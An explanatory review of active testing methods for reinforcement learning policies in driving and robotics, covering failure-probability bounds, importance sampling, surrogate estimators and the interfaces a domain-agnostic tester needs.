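# Domain-agnostic active testing of reinforcement learning policies for driving and robotics

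## Why random trials miss the rare failures of a trained policy

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. At each step, the program receives an observation, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. A training algorithm adjusts the program to increase the total reward. The result is a policy, a rule that maps observations to actions. The policy is often a neural network, a long formula whose numerical weights are learned in training rather than chosen by a programmer. Engineers train policies this way to steer cars, keep legged robots upright and move robot arms.

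In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind trained and tested policies for two such tasks. The first is to drive a racing car in TORCS, a driving simulator (a program that calculates how the physical world would respond to each action). At each step, the policy receives 15 numbers covering the car's position, its velocity and the nearby track. It earns reward for speed along the centre line, and hitting a wall ends the run with a large penalty. The second task is to keep a simulated humanoid standing. The policy receives 67 numbers about the joints and earns reward in proportion to the height of the head. If the head drops below 0.7 metres, the humanoid has fallen and the run ends with a large penalty.

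A rollout, or episode, is one run from start to finish. The scenario, x, is the group of settings that a tester can fix beforehand. For the car, x is the shape of the track, described by 12 numbers; for the humanoid, it is the starting pose. The scenario distribution, P_X, is how often each scenario should occur in use. A failure test is a yes-or-no check on a finished rollout, such as whether the car touched a wall or the humanoid fell. The failure probability, p, is the chance that the policy fails on a scenario drawn from P_X. It includes randomness within the rollout, since the policy can succeed on a track once and fail on the same track the next time.

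A policy can avoid every safety violation by ending each episode immediately, as GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) point out in *CORE-RL*. Their test therefore counts a rollout as a failure if the policy exceeds the safety budget or leaves the task unfinished.

### What an average hides

Researchers still mostly judge a policy by its expected return, the total reward averaged over many rollouts. Suppose a car earns 100 points on a clean drive, loses 1,000 in a crash, and crashes once in 100,000 drives. The crashes lower its average from 100 to about 99.99, and nobody comparing two versions of the policy would notice.

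A larger crash penalty does not solve this problem. A penalty of a billion points makes the true average very low, but a tester has to estimate the average from the rollouts run so far. That estimate stays at exactly 100 until one of the rollouts ends in a crash.

Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, measured the effect on simulated navigation tasks in which each episode has a safety budget of 25 cost points. One standard safe-training algorithm produced policies with a mean cost of 19, comfortably inside the budget, while their worst tenth of episodes averaged 139. (The other algorithms in the comparison broke the budget on average too, so there the mean did give a warning.)

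König, Marton and colleagues (2026) found much rarer failures on CartPole, a toy task of balancing a pole on a moving cart. In *VESPA*, they could not prove any of six policies safe for 200 steps, although all six had nearly perfect average returns. The policies were decision trees, which are far easier to analyse than neural networks, and the reward fully covered safety by giving a point for every step until the pole fell or the cart left its track. For one policy, they sampled 100 million starting states and found 12 that led to failure. A test of 1,000 episodes would have had about one chance in 8,000 of including such a state.

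Longer training does not reliably help either. Average return usually climbs fairly steadily during training, but when Uesato and colleagues tested 50 snapshots of a humanoid policy, the failure probability went up and down, and the final snapshot was not a safe choice. Training also uses random rollouts, so it rarely produces the failures it would have to correct.

### What a clean record proves

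The obvious remedy is to ignore reward and count failures. In random testing, the tester draws scenarios from P_X, runs the policy on each and applies the failure test. Say that n rollouts produce no failure at all. If the rollouts are independent, each one passes with probability 1 − p, and all n pass with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which a clean record would be only 5% likely:

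(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Any larger p would make the clean record less likely. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so the limit is about 3/n. Medical researchers use the same formula for small trials in which no patient suffers harm, as in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*.

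| Clean rollouts (n) | Exact 95% upper limit on p | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.30% |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 300 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100 million |

Fifty flawless trials of a robot arm, in other words, leave open a failure in every 17 attempts.

The limit is the largest failure rate that the clean trials cannot rule out, which is different from the chance that the next trial fails. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026), a paper on when software agents may act without review, calculates both for ten clean runs. The limit is 25.9%, but the chance of failure on the eleventh run is 8.3% if every failure rate was considered equally likely before the runs. Even a small failure rate makes failure likely over many actions. At 0.5% per action, the chance of at least one failure in 1,000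 actions is 99.3%.

Independence between trials also matters. It is easy to arrange in a simulator, and GS and colleagues draw a new starting state and new noise for every episode. It is harder to arrange with physical robots. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that trials may be correlated because they share a set-up or an operator, or because the robot runs continuously. Fifty correlated trials can provide much less information than the table suggests.

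### One failure in 100 million miles

Uesato and colleagues imagine a car company for which one at-fault accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million faultless miles. The company should deploy the car only if its failure probability is below one in 100 million per mile. If each mile counts as a rollout, setting 3/n equal to that target gives n = 300 million miles without a failure. They give 100 million miles as the minimum, but a car whose true failure rate is exactly at the threshold would complete that distance without an accident 37% of the time.

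If failure means a death, human drivers in the United States are already close to the target, with a projected 0.99 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in the first quarter of 2026, according to NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026). *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the same calculation to the human rate at the time, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and got 275 million failure-free miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

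That assumes a perfect record. Kalra and Paddock calculate that to measure a death rate of that size to within 20%, rather than only set an upper limit on it, the cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles and be involved in about 96 deaths. The amount of testing also grows as the product improves, because a failure rate ten times lower takes ten times as many trials to demonstrate. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) estimates that showing by sampling alone that a program fails at most once in a billion runs would take roughly three billion runs without a failure.

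### A humanoid that falls once in 110,000 rollouts

Simulated rollouts cost far less than road miles, but random testing can miss rare failures in simulation too. Uesato and colleagues evaluated five humanoid policies, and the median one fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Training had taken fewer than 300,000 episodes.

Suppose a tester is generous and spends 300,000 random rollouts on that policy, more than the whole of its training. The expected number of falls is 2.7. The probability of seeing none is

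(1 − 1/110,000)^300,000 ≈ e^(−2.73) ≈ 0.065,

or about 6.5%. One such tester in 15 would finish with a clean record. Few people test for longer than they train, and with 10,000 rollouts the chance of seeing no fall rises to 91%. In general, when failures are rare, c/p random rollouts miss all of them with probability e^(−c): 37% for 1/p rollouts, 13.5% for 2/p and 5% for 3/p. (An appendix to *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* puts the chance at 2/p above 50%, which does not follow from its own formula.)

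The 3/n bound holds here. A tester who sees no failures in 300,000 rollouts may claim a failure probability below one in 100,000, and the true probability is one in 110,000. But the tester would be wrong to conclude that the policy never falls.

Seeing one fall would not be enough to estimate the failure probability precisely either. Uesato and colleagues needed about 510,000 random rollouts to estimate it to within a factor of three with 95% confidence. When they used random testing to pick the most reliable of the 50 humanoid snapshots, 36 had not failed by the end, so they had no basis for choosing among those 36. The car was much easier to test. Its median policy crashed about once in 1,000 tracks, so random testing could be expected to find a crash in under three hours.

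### Why not read the code, or test everything?

An engineer can look for the faulty line in conventional software, but a neural network has no line of code that makes the car brake before a bend. The network runs on a short program of multiplications and additions, and its behaviour depends on all the weights together.

Formal verification tries to prove mathematically that no permitted input leads to a failure. This can work for small networks, but Corso, Moss and colleagues (2021) write in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* that networks with millions or billions of weights are generally too large. Testers have to treat these networks as black boxes, choosing the inputs and watching the results. The tools have improved since then, but in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and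 colleagues (2026) still call neural network verification an open problem. A typical question in that contest is whether small changes to one image can alter a network's answer. Verifying a policy is harder, because the policy acts hundreds of times in a row and each action changes what it observes next.

König and colleagues had trouble verifying policies over those repeated steps, even when the policies were decision trees. Their verifier tracks the set of all states the policy could reach and splits it wherever the policy would act differently. On CartPole, it ran out of memory in 40 of 48 runs of their method, and they could not get a proof covering all 200 steps for any policy. They did get complete proofs in 53 of 60 runs on another toy task, driving a weak car out of a valley. But the method requires known equations for the environment, which a tester of road traffic or of a robot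 handling soft objects seldom has.

Exhaustive testing would take too long. Trying only ten values for each of the 12 numbers that describe a racing track gives 10^12 tracks. The timings Uesato and colleagues report imply about ten seconds per rollout, so a single machine would need more than 300,000 years to run them all. Even then, a dangerous bend could lie between two of the tested values, and the car might still fail on a track it had completed once. Real roads take many more than 12 numbers to describe. In *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng (2024) call this combination of very rare dangerous events and a very large search space the curse of rarity.

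Random testing spends most of its rollouts on scenarios that the policy handles easily. Active testing uses the results so far to choose the next rollout. If the car scrapes the wall on a tight left-hand bend, the tester tries more tracks with similar bends and fewer long straights, and so gets more out of the available rollouts, hours or money. Uesato and colleagues used the failures of weaker versions of the same policies to guide their tests. In the median case, they found failures with 198 times fewer rollouts than random testing on the car and 3,100 times fewer on the humanoid. They used much the same algorithm for both tasks and built no model of racing or balance by hand. A method that can be used in a new application without such a model is called domain-agnostic. Two simulated tasks are weak evidence for such a broad label, and it remains to be seen whether one method can work for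 a car in traffic, a robot that breaks when it falls and a robot arm in a room that someone rearranges after the tests.

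## Three aims of active testing: finding failures, estimating risk and mapping performance

In active testing, the tester runs the policy on one scenario, applies the failure test and records the outcome C, which is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. The tester then uses a formula called an acquisition rule to score the candidate scenarios based on the results so far, and either runs the one with the highest score or draws one at random, favoring higher scores. The scores often come from a failure predictor, a learned function f(x) that estimates the chance of failure in scenario x and uses far fewer resources than a rollout. The policy does not change during the test.

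Some methods adapt to test results more than others. In *Sample Efficient Model Evaluation*, Yilmaz, Hayes and colleagues (2021) choose all their test points before seeing any results, so their method falls just outside the definition of active testing. Uesato and colleagues train their predictor on weaker versions of the policy and do not update it during the test. Other methods retrain the predictor after every rollout.

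Some papers use "active" in another sense. *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2024) uses "active policy testing" for methods that change the simulator while the policy is running, for example by altering the weather or a pedestrian's speed. A tester can introduce such disturbances with or without learning from earlier rollouts.

### One driving record, three different next tests

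A tester may want to find a failure, to estimate the failure probability, or to map how well the policy performs in every scenario. Suppose a driving policy has this record:

| Road | Share of use | Runs so far | Failures so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 98.9% | 100 | 1 |
| Icy | 1% | 20 | 10 |
| Gravel | 0.1% | 0 | none |

To find another failure, the tester should go back to the ice, where half the runs have failed.

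To estimate the overall failure probability, the tester should run the car on a dry road. One failure in 100 dry-road runs is compatible with a true rate from about 0.03% to 5%, and because nearly all the driving is on dry roads, the overall estimate is almost as uncertain. An error of ten percentage points in the failure rate on ice would shift the overall estimate by only a tenth of a percentage point.

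To map performance, the tester should try gravel, because there are no results for it. Gravel's rarity hardly matters, since the map must cover every kind of road.

Uesato and colleagues show that the fastest way to find a failure is to repeatedly run the scenario in which the policy is most likely to fail, provided the tester knows which scenario that is. A learned predictor may be wrong about its top scenario, so in practice they draw 1,000 tracks or 10,000 poses from P_X, run the one with the highest predicted chance of failure, and repeat with a fresh batch until the policy fails.

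A search for failures can keep finding the same crash, which *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) describes as the drawback of failure search in general. An engineer learns little more from ten crashes on one icy bend than from the first. Mazouni and colleagues argue that testers should look for varied failures rather than as many as possible. Corso and colleagues describe another variant, in which the tester looks for the failure most likely to occur in use.

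In *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026) map a policy's performance on a real robot arm. They vary an object's position on an 11-by-11 grid, the table height and the camera viewpoint, and predict a score for every combination, including the many they never run. The map shows where the policy does badly, which a single success rate would hide, and engineers need this information to decide which demonstrations to record for further training. The acquisition rules favour trials that should reduce uncertainty across the whole map.

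### Why chosen tests bias an estimate

In the driving record, the car failed 11 of 120 runs, a rate of 9.2%. This is a poor estimate of the car's failure probability because the tester put a sixth of the runs on ice, where the car does only 1% of its driving. Leaving gravel aside, weighting each road's failure rate by its share of the car's driving gives 0.989 × 1% + 0.01 × 50%, or about 1.5%.

*Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) works out this kind of correction for tests chosen one at a time. It mainly studies classifiers, programs that sort images into categories. Testing one means paying someone to label images and comparing the labels with the classifier's answers. If the tester buys labels only for the images on which the classifier is least certain, the classifier will look worse than it is.

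They start with a pool of N unlabelled images and a budget of M labels. At step m, they draw one of the remaining images at random, where q_m is the probability of drawing the one they get. They then observe its loss L_m, which for a pass-or-fail test is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. The estimate is a weighted average:

estimate = (1/M) × Σ v_m L_m,

where v_m = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × [1/((N − m + 1) q_m) − 1].

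The product (N − m + 1) q_m is the image's chance of selection divided by its chance in an even draw from the remaining images. If the two chances are equal, the weight is 1. Early in testing a large pool, the weight is about one half for an image with twice the even chance and about four for an image with a quarter of it. If the budget covers the whole pool, every weight is 1 and the estimate is exact. For smaller budgets, the estimate is unbiased, meaning that it would be right on average over many repetitions of the test, as long as every remaining image has some chance of selection. Three of the same researchers had already devised this formula, called the levelled unbiased risk estimator (LURE), for training.

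Well-chosen odds also make the estimate more precise. If the tester could draw images in proportion to their true losses, a single label would give the exact answer, because an image with a higher loss would have a proportionately lower weight, so every weighted loss would be the same. Nobody knows the losses in advance, so Kossen and colleagues predict them with a second model. This model is a surrogate, an easy-to-run substitute for a test that takes more time or effort. A failure predictor is also a surrogate. With surrogates, they needed about a quarter as many labels as random testing for the same precision on two simpler sets of images, and about half as many on a harder set.

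The surrogate's predictions must be able to differ from those of the model under test. When the researchers used one classifier as its own surrogate, active testing did worse than random testing, probably because the classifier's confidence predicted its errors poorly.

Testers often have less data for training a surrogate when they test a policy than when they test a classifier. A classifier's training data consists of labelled images, which can also train a surrogate. A robot arm's training data usually consists of successful demonstrations. Liao and colleagues point out that a surrogate cannot learn to predict failure from these, so they train theirs only on test results. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, produces a record of failures during training, which a surrogate can learn from.

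### The best odds when rollouts are random

A tester of driving policies can usually draw new scenarios from P_X without limit, so there is no fixed pool to use up. The correction then reduces to a standard technique, importance sampling. The tester draws scenarios from a proposal distribution Q in place of P_X, and multiplies each outcome by the importance weight

W(x) = p_X(x)/q(x),

where p_X and q are the probability densities of P_X and Q. If f(x) is the true chance of failure in scenario x, then

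p = ∫ f(x) p_X(x) dx = ∫ f(x) W(x) q(x) dx.

The right-hand side is the average of W × C over scenarios from Q, so the tester can estimate p by averaging W × C over n rollouts. This works for any Q that gives nonzero probability to every scenario in which the policy can fail, a condition that *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (2025) also states.

The choice of Q affects only the variance, a measure of how widely the estimate would scatter if the tester repeated the whole test. Because C is always 0 or 1, C² equals C, and the variance of one weighted outcome is

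∫ p_X(x)² f(x)/q(x) dx − p².

Only the integral depends on Q. For two groups of scenarios with shares of use P₁ and P₂ and failure chances f₁ and f₂, the integral becomes P₁²f₁/q₁ + P₂²f₂/q₂, where the testing shares q₁ and q₂ add up to 1. This sum is smallest when each group's testing share is proportional to its P√f. Uesato and colleagues prove that, in general, the best proposal is proportional to p_X(x) × √f(x).

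The square root comes from the randomness within a rollout. *Cross-Entropy Based Importance Sampling for Stochastic Simulation Models* (2018) distinguishes simulators that always return the same outcome for the same input from those that do not, and *Importance Sampling and its Optimality for Stochastic Simulation Models* (Chen and Choe, 2017) studies the best proposal for the random case. If each scenario always passed or always failed, f would be 0 or 1 everywhere, so f and √f would be equal and the tester could use either.

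In between, it can make a large difference. Kossen and colleagues draw test points in proportion to the expected loss, which is f for a pass-or-fail test. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) instead gives the square root of the expected squared loss, which is √f for the same test.

### A car that rarely meets ice

Suppose 99.9% of a car's starts are ordinary and the policy fails on one in a million of them. The other 0.1% are icy, and it fails on one in 100 of those. The overall failure probability is

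0.999 × 0.000001 + 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.000011,

or 1.1 in 100,000. Icy starts account for 91% of the failures.

Under the square-root rule, ordinary starts get a weight of 0.999 × √0.000001 = 0.000999 and icy starts get a weight of 0.001 × √0.01 = 0.0001. Dividing each weight by their total gives icy starts about 9.1% of the tests. The table compares this plan with three others.

| Test plan | Share of tests on icy starts | Average tests to first failure | Variance relative to random testing |
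|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 0.1% | 91,000 | 1 |
| In proportion to P_X × √f | 9.1% | 1,100 | 0.11 |
| In proportion to P_X × f | 90.9% | 110 | 1 |
| Icy starts only | 100% | 100 | Estimate settles 9% too low |

The square-root rule cuts the variance to about a ninth of that of random testing. To estimate p with a standard error of 20% of p, random testing would need about 2.3 million rollouts and the square-root rule about 250,000.

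With the square root, the tester runs 91% of its tests on ordinary starts, even though they cause only 9% of the failures, and each ordinary start has 100 times the weight of an icy one. If the tester uses f without the square root, ordinary starts get so few tests that the ratio rises to 10,000. A single ordinary failure then throws off the whole estimate, and the variance is as high as under random testing.

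Testing only icy starts finds a failure soonest and gives an estimate of 1 in 100,000 instead of 1.1 in 100,000. That might be close enough, but a tester could be confident of that only after checking that ordinary starts are as safe as they seem.

*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) argues that estimating the failure probability will also uncover failures, including the most likely one. That holds here, but estimation takes 1,100 tests on average to find the first failure, compared with 100 for a search that stays on the ice. The extra tests may not matter in a fast simulator, but they would matter a great deal for a robot that takes an hour to reset.

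The example also shows why active testing tends to speed up the search for a failure much more than the estimation of failure probability. Compared with random testing, it makes the search about 900 times faster and the estimate nine times faster. Uesato and colleagues found a similar gap with the humanoid. Their predictor cut the rollouts needed to find a fall 3,100-fold, but it cut those needed to estimate the failure probability only 34-fold, to 15,000.

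### When the predictor misses the ice

All of this assumes that f is right. Suppose the predictor wrongly gives icy starts a failure chance of one in a trillion but is right about ordinary starts. The square-root rule then assigns only about one test in a million to icy starts, and each icy start has a weight of about 1,000.

In a run of a million tests, there is a 99% chance of seeing no icy failure. The estimate then averages about one in a million, which is about one eleventh of the true rate. In the other 1% of runs, one icy failure adds one in a thousand to the estimate and makes it about 90 times too high. The estimator is unbiased because the average over all runs is still correct. But a tester who does only one run will almost certainly conclude that the car is far safer than it is. The variance is about 900 times that of random testing. If the predictor gave icy starts no chance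 of failure, the tester would never try one, and no number of tests would correct the estimate.

Several methods can limit the damage. Kossen and colleagues set a minimum probability for every test point. Yilmaz and colleagues mix the model's predicted probabilities with a 50–50 guess weighted at 10%. Uesato and colleagues suggest replacing √f with a smaller power of f if the predictions may be too low, which brings the test distribution closer to P_X. They also suggest running random testing alongside active testing and using the random estimate if random testing finds several failures. This at most doubles the amount of testing compared with random testing alone.

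Mixing in random tests works well for the car. Suppose the tester draws half the scenarios from P_X and half from the square-root proposal, and calculates the weights for the mixture. If the predictor has missed the ice, the variance is 1.9 times that of random testing, down from 900 times without mixing. If the predictor was right, the variance is still 8.7 times lower than under random testing. Mixing loses little precision here because the ideal plan already uses most of its tests on ordinary starts.

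### Predicting the scenarios nobody ran

Weights have other drawbacks. A poor predictor early in a test leaves some results with badly chosen weights, and LURE cannot revise them after the predictor improves. The same four researchers proposed an alternative: Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2022), in *Active Surrogate Estimators*, use the test results only to train the surrogate, then average its predictions over the whole pool. For a pass-or-fail test, the estimate is simply

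(1/N) × Σ f(x_i),

where the sum covers every scenario in the pool, tested or not. There are no weights, and the tester can always run the highest-scoring candidate instead of drawing at random. The acquisition rule favours points where more data could change the surrogate's prediction and where the policy or model under test seems likely to do badly.

One experiment tested a classifier of handwritten digits, trained without any sevens, on a pool of 60,000 digits that included them. The surrogate estimate was more accurate than both LURE and random testing, and LURE's error sometimes jumped when the tester drew an ambiguous or mislabelled digit. Both active methods did badly when the researchers did not retrain the surrogate. In another experiment, where the test images resembled the training images, the surrogate estimate beat LURE without using any test labels. It therefore relied entirely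 on the assumption that the test images were like the training images.

*Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025), however, found LURE the more reliable choice when using surrogates that needed little compute and were not retrained. LURE's error was typically 25% to 50% lower than that of random testing. A tester normally runs a test only once and so cannot see how much the estimate would vary. The paper therefore calculates a margin of error by resampling the weighted results, and its nominal 95% intervals contained the true value 88% of the time.

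Ashouritaklimi and colleagues found a persistent bias in the surrogate estimates, which also lack valid confidence intervals without further assumptions. LURE did worse than random testing on image sets where the surrogate predicted the losses poorly. Their method combines the two. A model that needs little compute predicts the loss for every item in the pool, and LURE estimates how far the average prediction is from the true average loss. If the weight given to the predictions is fixed, a bad predictor can add noise to the estimate but not bias. The combined method was usually the most accurate in their experiments.

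The errors in these experiments are all common enough to appear within a few hundred labels. For a failure rate of one in 100,000, weighted estimates seem a safer basis for a claim about risk than surrogate estimates. If the surrogate misses the ice, its estimate leaves out 91% of the risk, and nothing in the formula corrects this. Weighted estimates can be just as misleading in a single run, but the tester can limit this danger by mixing in random tests. A surrogate is better suited to mapping, which requires predictions for untested scenarios.

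### Active learning, formal verification and old data

Active testing, like active learning, uses earlier results to choose the next data point, but it evaluates a fixed policy instead of training a model. It therefore needs different acquisition rules. A common rule in active learning avoids points whose outcomes are inherently random, because more data will not make them predictable. A tester estimating risk cannot ignore such points, for example an icy start that ends in a crash half the time. When Kossen and colleagues tried that rule for testing a classifier, it did worse than a simple rule that favoured uncertain predictions of any kind. Active testing can still use active learning to train its surrogate.

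Unlike formal verification, active testing cannot prove that no failure exists, and a search that finds none is only weak evidence of that. The 3/n upper limit does not apply to the overall failure probability, because it assumes that the tester drew the scenarios from P_X. After 300 runs on ice without a failure, the tester can put an upper limit of 1% on the failure rate on ice, but has no limit for any other road.

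Off-policy evaluation uses records of one policy's behaviour to estimate how well a new policy would perform, without running the new policy. It often uses importance weights too, but they correct for differences between the two policies' actions. The evaluator also cannot request more rollouts for situations that the records barely cover. If the recorded policy never drove on ice, the records contain no evidence about how the new one would perform there. Mazouni and colleagues describe a related search method that recombines recorded episodes into new ones in which the policy would probably fail. The search does not run the policy, so the tester has to check afterwards that the policy would really act that way.

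## What a domain-agnostic tester must still be told

A domain-agnostic method needs no hand-built model of the application, but somebody still has to tell it what it may vary and what counts as a failure. Uesato and colleagues ask for little: their tester must be able to draw scenarios quickly from P_X, run the policy on any of them and see whether it failed. Most active testing methods need some version of the following:

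- a scenario space, which lists the settings the tester can fix and the range of each;
- a scenario distribution;
- a reset, which sets up the chosen scenario and starts a new rollout;
- a failure test;
- often a measure of similarity, which determines how far a result in one scenario should change the prediction for another.

This list is the interface between the testing method and the application. A method is domain-agnostic if the same algorithm runs on every application for which someone has filled in the list. The term describes only the algorithm, and filling in the list can still take considerable expertise.

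### The interface for a car, a robot arm and a quadruped

Kang, You and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested a policy that drives in CARLA, a simulator of city traffic. Liao and colleagues tested a real robot arm at a table. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, tested walking policies for a four-legged robot by training a second policy to disturb it. The testing methods differ, but all three groups had to supply much the same kinds of information.

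| | Car in CARLA | Robot arm | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario space | 66 numbers for the route, the weather, the car's starting state and the other vehicles | Object position, table height, camera viewpoint | Speed commands, errors in measured body tilt, pushes |
| Scenario distribution | 100 starting scenarios, which the testers then alter | Every valid combination counts equally | Hand-set limits, with no frequencies |
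| Reset | Automatic | An operator rearranges the table | Automatic in simulation |
| Failure test | A collision, or no arrival within 200 steps | A hand-given grade for progress | A fall, or a collision of the robot's body |
| Similarity | Depends on the testing method | A learned scale for each setting | Disturbances must change smoothly |

Much of the domain knowledge a tester needs is in the ranges allowed for each disturbance. A push of 10,000 newtons on a 50-kilogram robot, about 20 times its weight, would knock over any quadruped and teach the tester nothing. Shi and colleagues therefore set their limits from experience with robots in the field, and in one experiment allowed at most 100 newtons in each direction. They included errors in body tilt but left out errors in the joint sensors, which are negligible on modern robots. With no restriction on how fast the errors could change,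 the disturbing policy switched between the largest positive and negative values. Real sensor errors do not behave like that, so they added a penalty for abrupt changes. These choices would be hard to make without knowing about quadrupeds.

For the arm, 121 object positions, three table heights and three camera viewpoints give 1,089 combinations. Only 804 were valid for two of the tasks, because the arm could not reach the rest. For the third task, the number fell to 723, because some starting positions would have made the objects overlap. Lighting and object orientation never changed, so the resulting map would not show whether a policy fails in dim light. The ranges also affect which setting seems to matter most. Liao and colleagues found the policy most sensitive to object position and least to table height, but they note that this depends on how far they moved each one. The untrained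 table height was one inch from the trained ones, while the untrained camera position was about 2.5 feet away.

A wrong scenario distribution produces a wrong failure probability. In the earlier example of a car that rarely meets ice, icy starts made up 0.1% of use and the car failed 1.1 times in 100,000. If the true share of icy starts is 0.2%, the car fails 2.1 times in 100,000. Active testing cannot detect this error because it takes the distribution as given.

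Resetting is trivial in a simulator. With the arm, each trial took about a minute, including rearranging the table, so all 2,331 trials took roughly 39 hours. Moving to a real robot can also shrink the scenario space. Shi and colleagues could control the force of a push only in simulation, so they left pushes out of their trials on the physical quadruped.

Liao and colleagues measure similarity with a kernel, a formula for how closely the results in two scenarios should agree. One of their surrogates uses a kernel in which two scenarios that differ by a distance d in a single setting have a correlation of

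exp(−d²/ℓ²),

where the program learns the length ℓ from the results so far. If ℓ is six inches for object position, the correlation is 0.78 for positions three inches apart, 0.37 for six inches and 0.02 for a foot. The program learns a separate ℓ for each setting, so nobody has to decide beforehand that position matters more than table height. Someone does have to turn the viewpoints "back", "right" and "back-right" into numbers before the formula can use them.

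### Methods that need more from the environment

A method can treat the policy as a black box and still need more access to the environment than the interface provides.

Tappler, Cano Córdoba and colleagues (2022), in *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning*, tested policies that play Super Mario Bros. They first find a reference solution, a sequence of actions that completes the level, without using the policy. Their program tries one action after another, and when Mario dies, it returns to the last point with an untried action and continues from there. A boundary state is a point on the finished route where the level can still be won but a wrong action leads to certain death.

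To run a test, the researchers replay the reference solution up to a boundary state, hand control to the policy and check whether Mario survives the next 40 steps. They run each test ten times to allow for randomness. A policy with a large choice of moves failed about 38% of these tests, and one that could only run fast and jump to the right failed 10%. Further tests that start slightly before or after a boundary state, on the reference route, exposed failures that the boundary states alone had missed. The researchers don't start tests from positions that are already lost, because every policy would fail from there.

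Tappler and colleagues need no equations for the game. They do need a way to continue from earlier points in it, and a small set of actions. If an action has random results, the program must repeat it to see them all. To see a result that occurs 10% of the time with 90% confidence takes

ln(1 − 0.9)/ln(1 − 0.1) ≈ 22

repetitions of every action in every state. The search for Mario used only two actions and took a few minutes on a laptop. A car can steer and brake by any amount, and a physical robot cannot go back to the moment before it fell.

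Pranger, Chockler and colleagues (2024), in *Test Where Decisions Matter*, need a full model of the environment, which lists the probability of every next state for every action in every state. From it they calculate e(s, a), the best chance of staying safe that any policy could still have after taking action a in state s. The importance of the state is the gap between its best and worst actions:

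importance(s) = max e(s, a) − min e(s, a).

Suppose a drone beside a building has a 99% chance of staying safe if it turns left and a 40% chance if it turns right. The state's importance is the difference between these, 0.59, so the tester should check which way the policy turns. If a gust has left the drone with a 5% chance of staying safe whatever it does, the importance is zero and the tester can skip the state.

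The tester queries the policy for its action in the most important states, deletes the other actions in those states from the model and repeats the calculation. It also calculates the lowest chance of safety that any choices in the untested states could produce. If that lowest chance is high enough, the policy is safe from the state in question and the tester can stop. On a small grid with a lava pit, querying the policy in 33 states was enough to classify all 196 as safe or unsafe. Choosing the states at random required querying almost all of them.

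In another experiment, Pranger and colleagues tested drone policies on a model with 25,517 states, requiring at least a 95% chance of avoiding buildings and staying within bounds. In the second-strongest of five wind settings, the policy was at fault in only 15 states. Random testing of the same policy produced about 613 failed tests. Few of these tests can have started in those 15 states, which are less than 0.1% of the total. Nearly all the others must have come from states where no policy could meet the standard, or from bad luck with the wind.

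These results are proved only for a hand-built model, and a domain-agnostic method is not supposed to need one.

### A common interface in software

*Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source tool that implements part of the interface in software. Most simulators for reinforcement learning have a reset function, which starts an episode, and a step function, which carries out one action. Gimitest wraps both so that the tester's own code can run before and after each call. That code might change the starting state, add noise to an observation or check for a failure. The paper applies the tool to a lunar lander, a pole on a cart, a car in a valley, the board game Connect Four and a simulation in which several agents hunt for food.

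The user still supplies the search method, the scenario space and the failure test. For the lander, Gross and colleagues kept the terrain fixed, varied only the initial push in two directions, and counted crashing or flying out of view as a failure. They had not yet studied environments that rely on outside simulators such as CARLA, and the tool could not run tests in parallel.

An older interface has needed similar work for each application. In *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020) describe a search for the most likely failure that needs only three functions: start the simulation, advance it by one step and check whether it has ended. They apply it to a pole on a cart, a car at a pedestrian crossing and collision-avoidance software for aircraft. Each has its own definition of failure, set of disturbances and measure of how likely those disturbances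 are.

Language models may take over some of this work. Gross and colleagues had GPT-4 read the source code of the pole-balancing task, pick out settings such as gravity and pole length, and write tests that varied them. Newer models could probably do the same for much larger simulators. Someone would still have to check that the settings varied within realistic ranges.

### Five premises behind the claim of transfer

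The argument that one active testing method can serve a car, a robot arm and a quadruped rests on five premises:

1. Testers can reduce every domain to this interface.
2. A program can judge failure automatically.
3. Failures follow patterns, so past results predict new ones.
4. Testers can afford enough data to learn the pattern.
5. The policy and its environment stay as they were during the tests.

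The algorithm cannot run without the interface and the failure test. Active testing has no advantage over random testing unless there is a pattern and enough data to learn it. The results may no longer apply if the policy or the environment changes. The material so far is enough to examine the first two premises, and the later sections test premises 3 to 5.

### Does the interface fit every domain?

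A tester needs to be told almost nothing about a simulator's settings. The aircraft simulator that Koren and colleagues describe contains detailed models of sensors, planes and pilots. The tester chooses seeds, the numbers that start a random number generator, instead of controlling each model separately. Any simulator that draws random numbers could offer the same interface, and nobody would have to list its settings.

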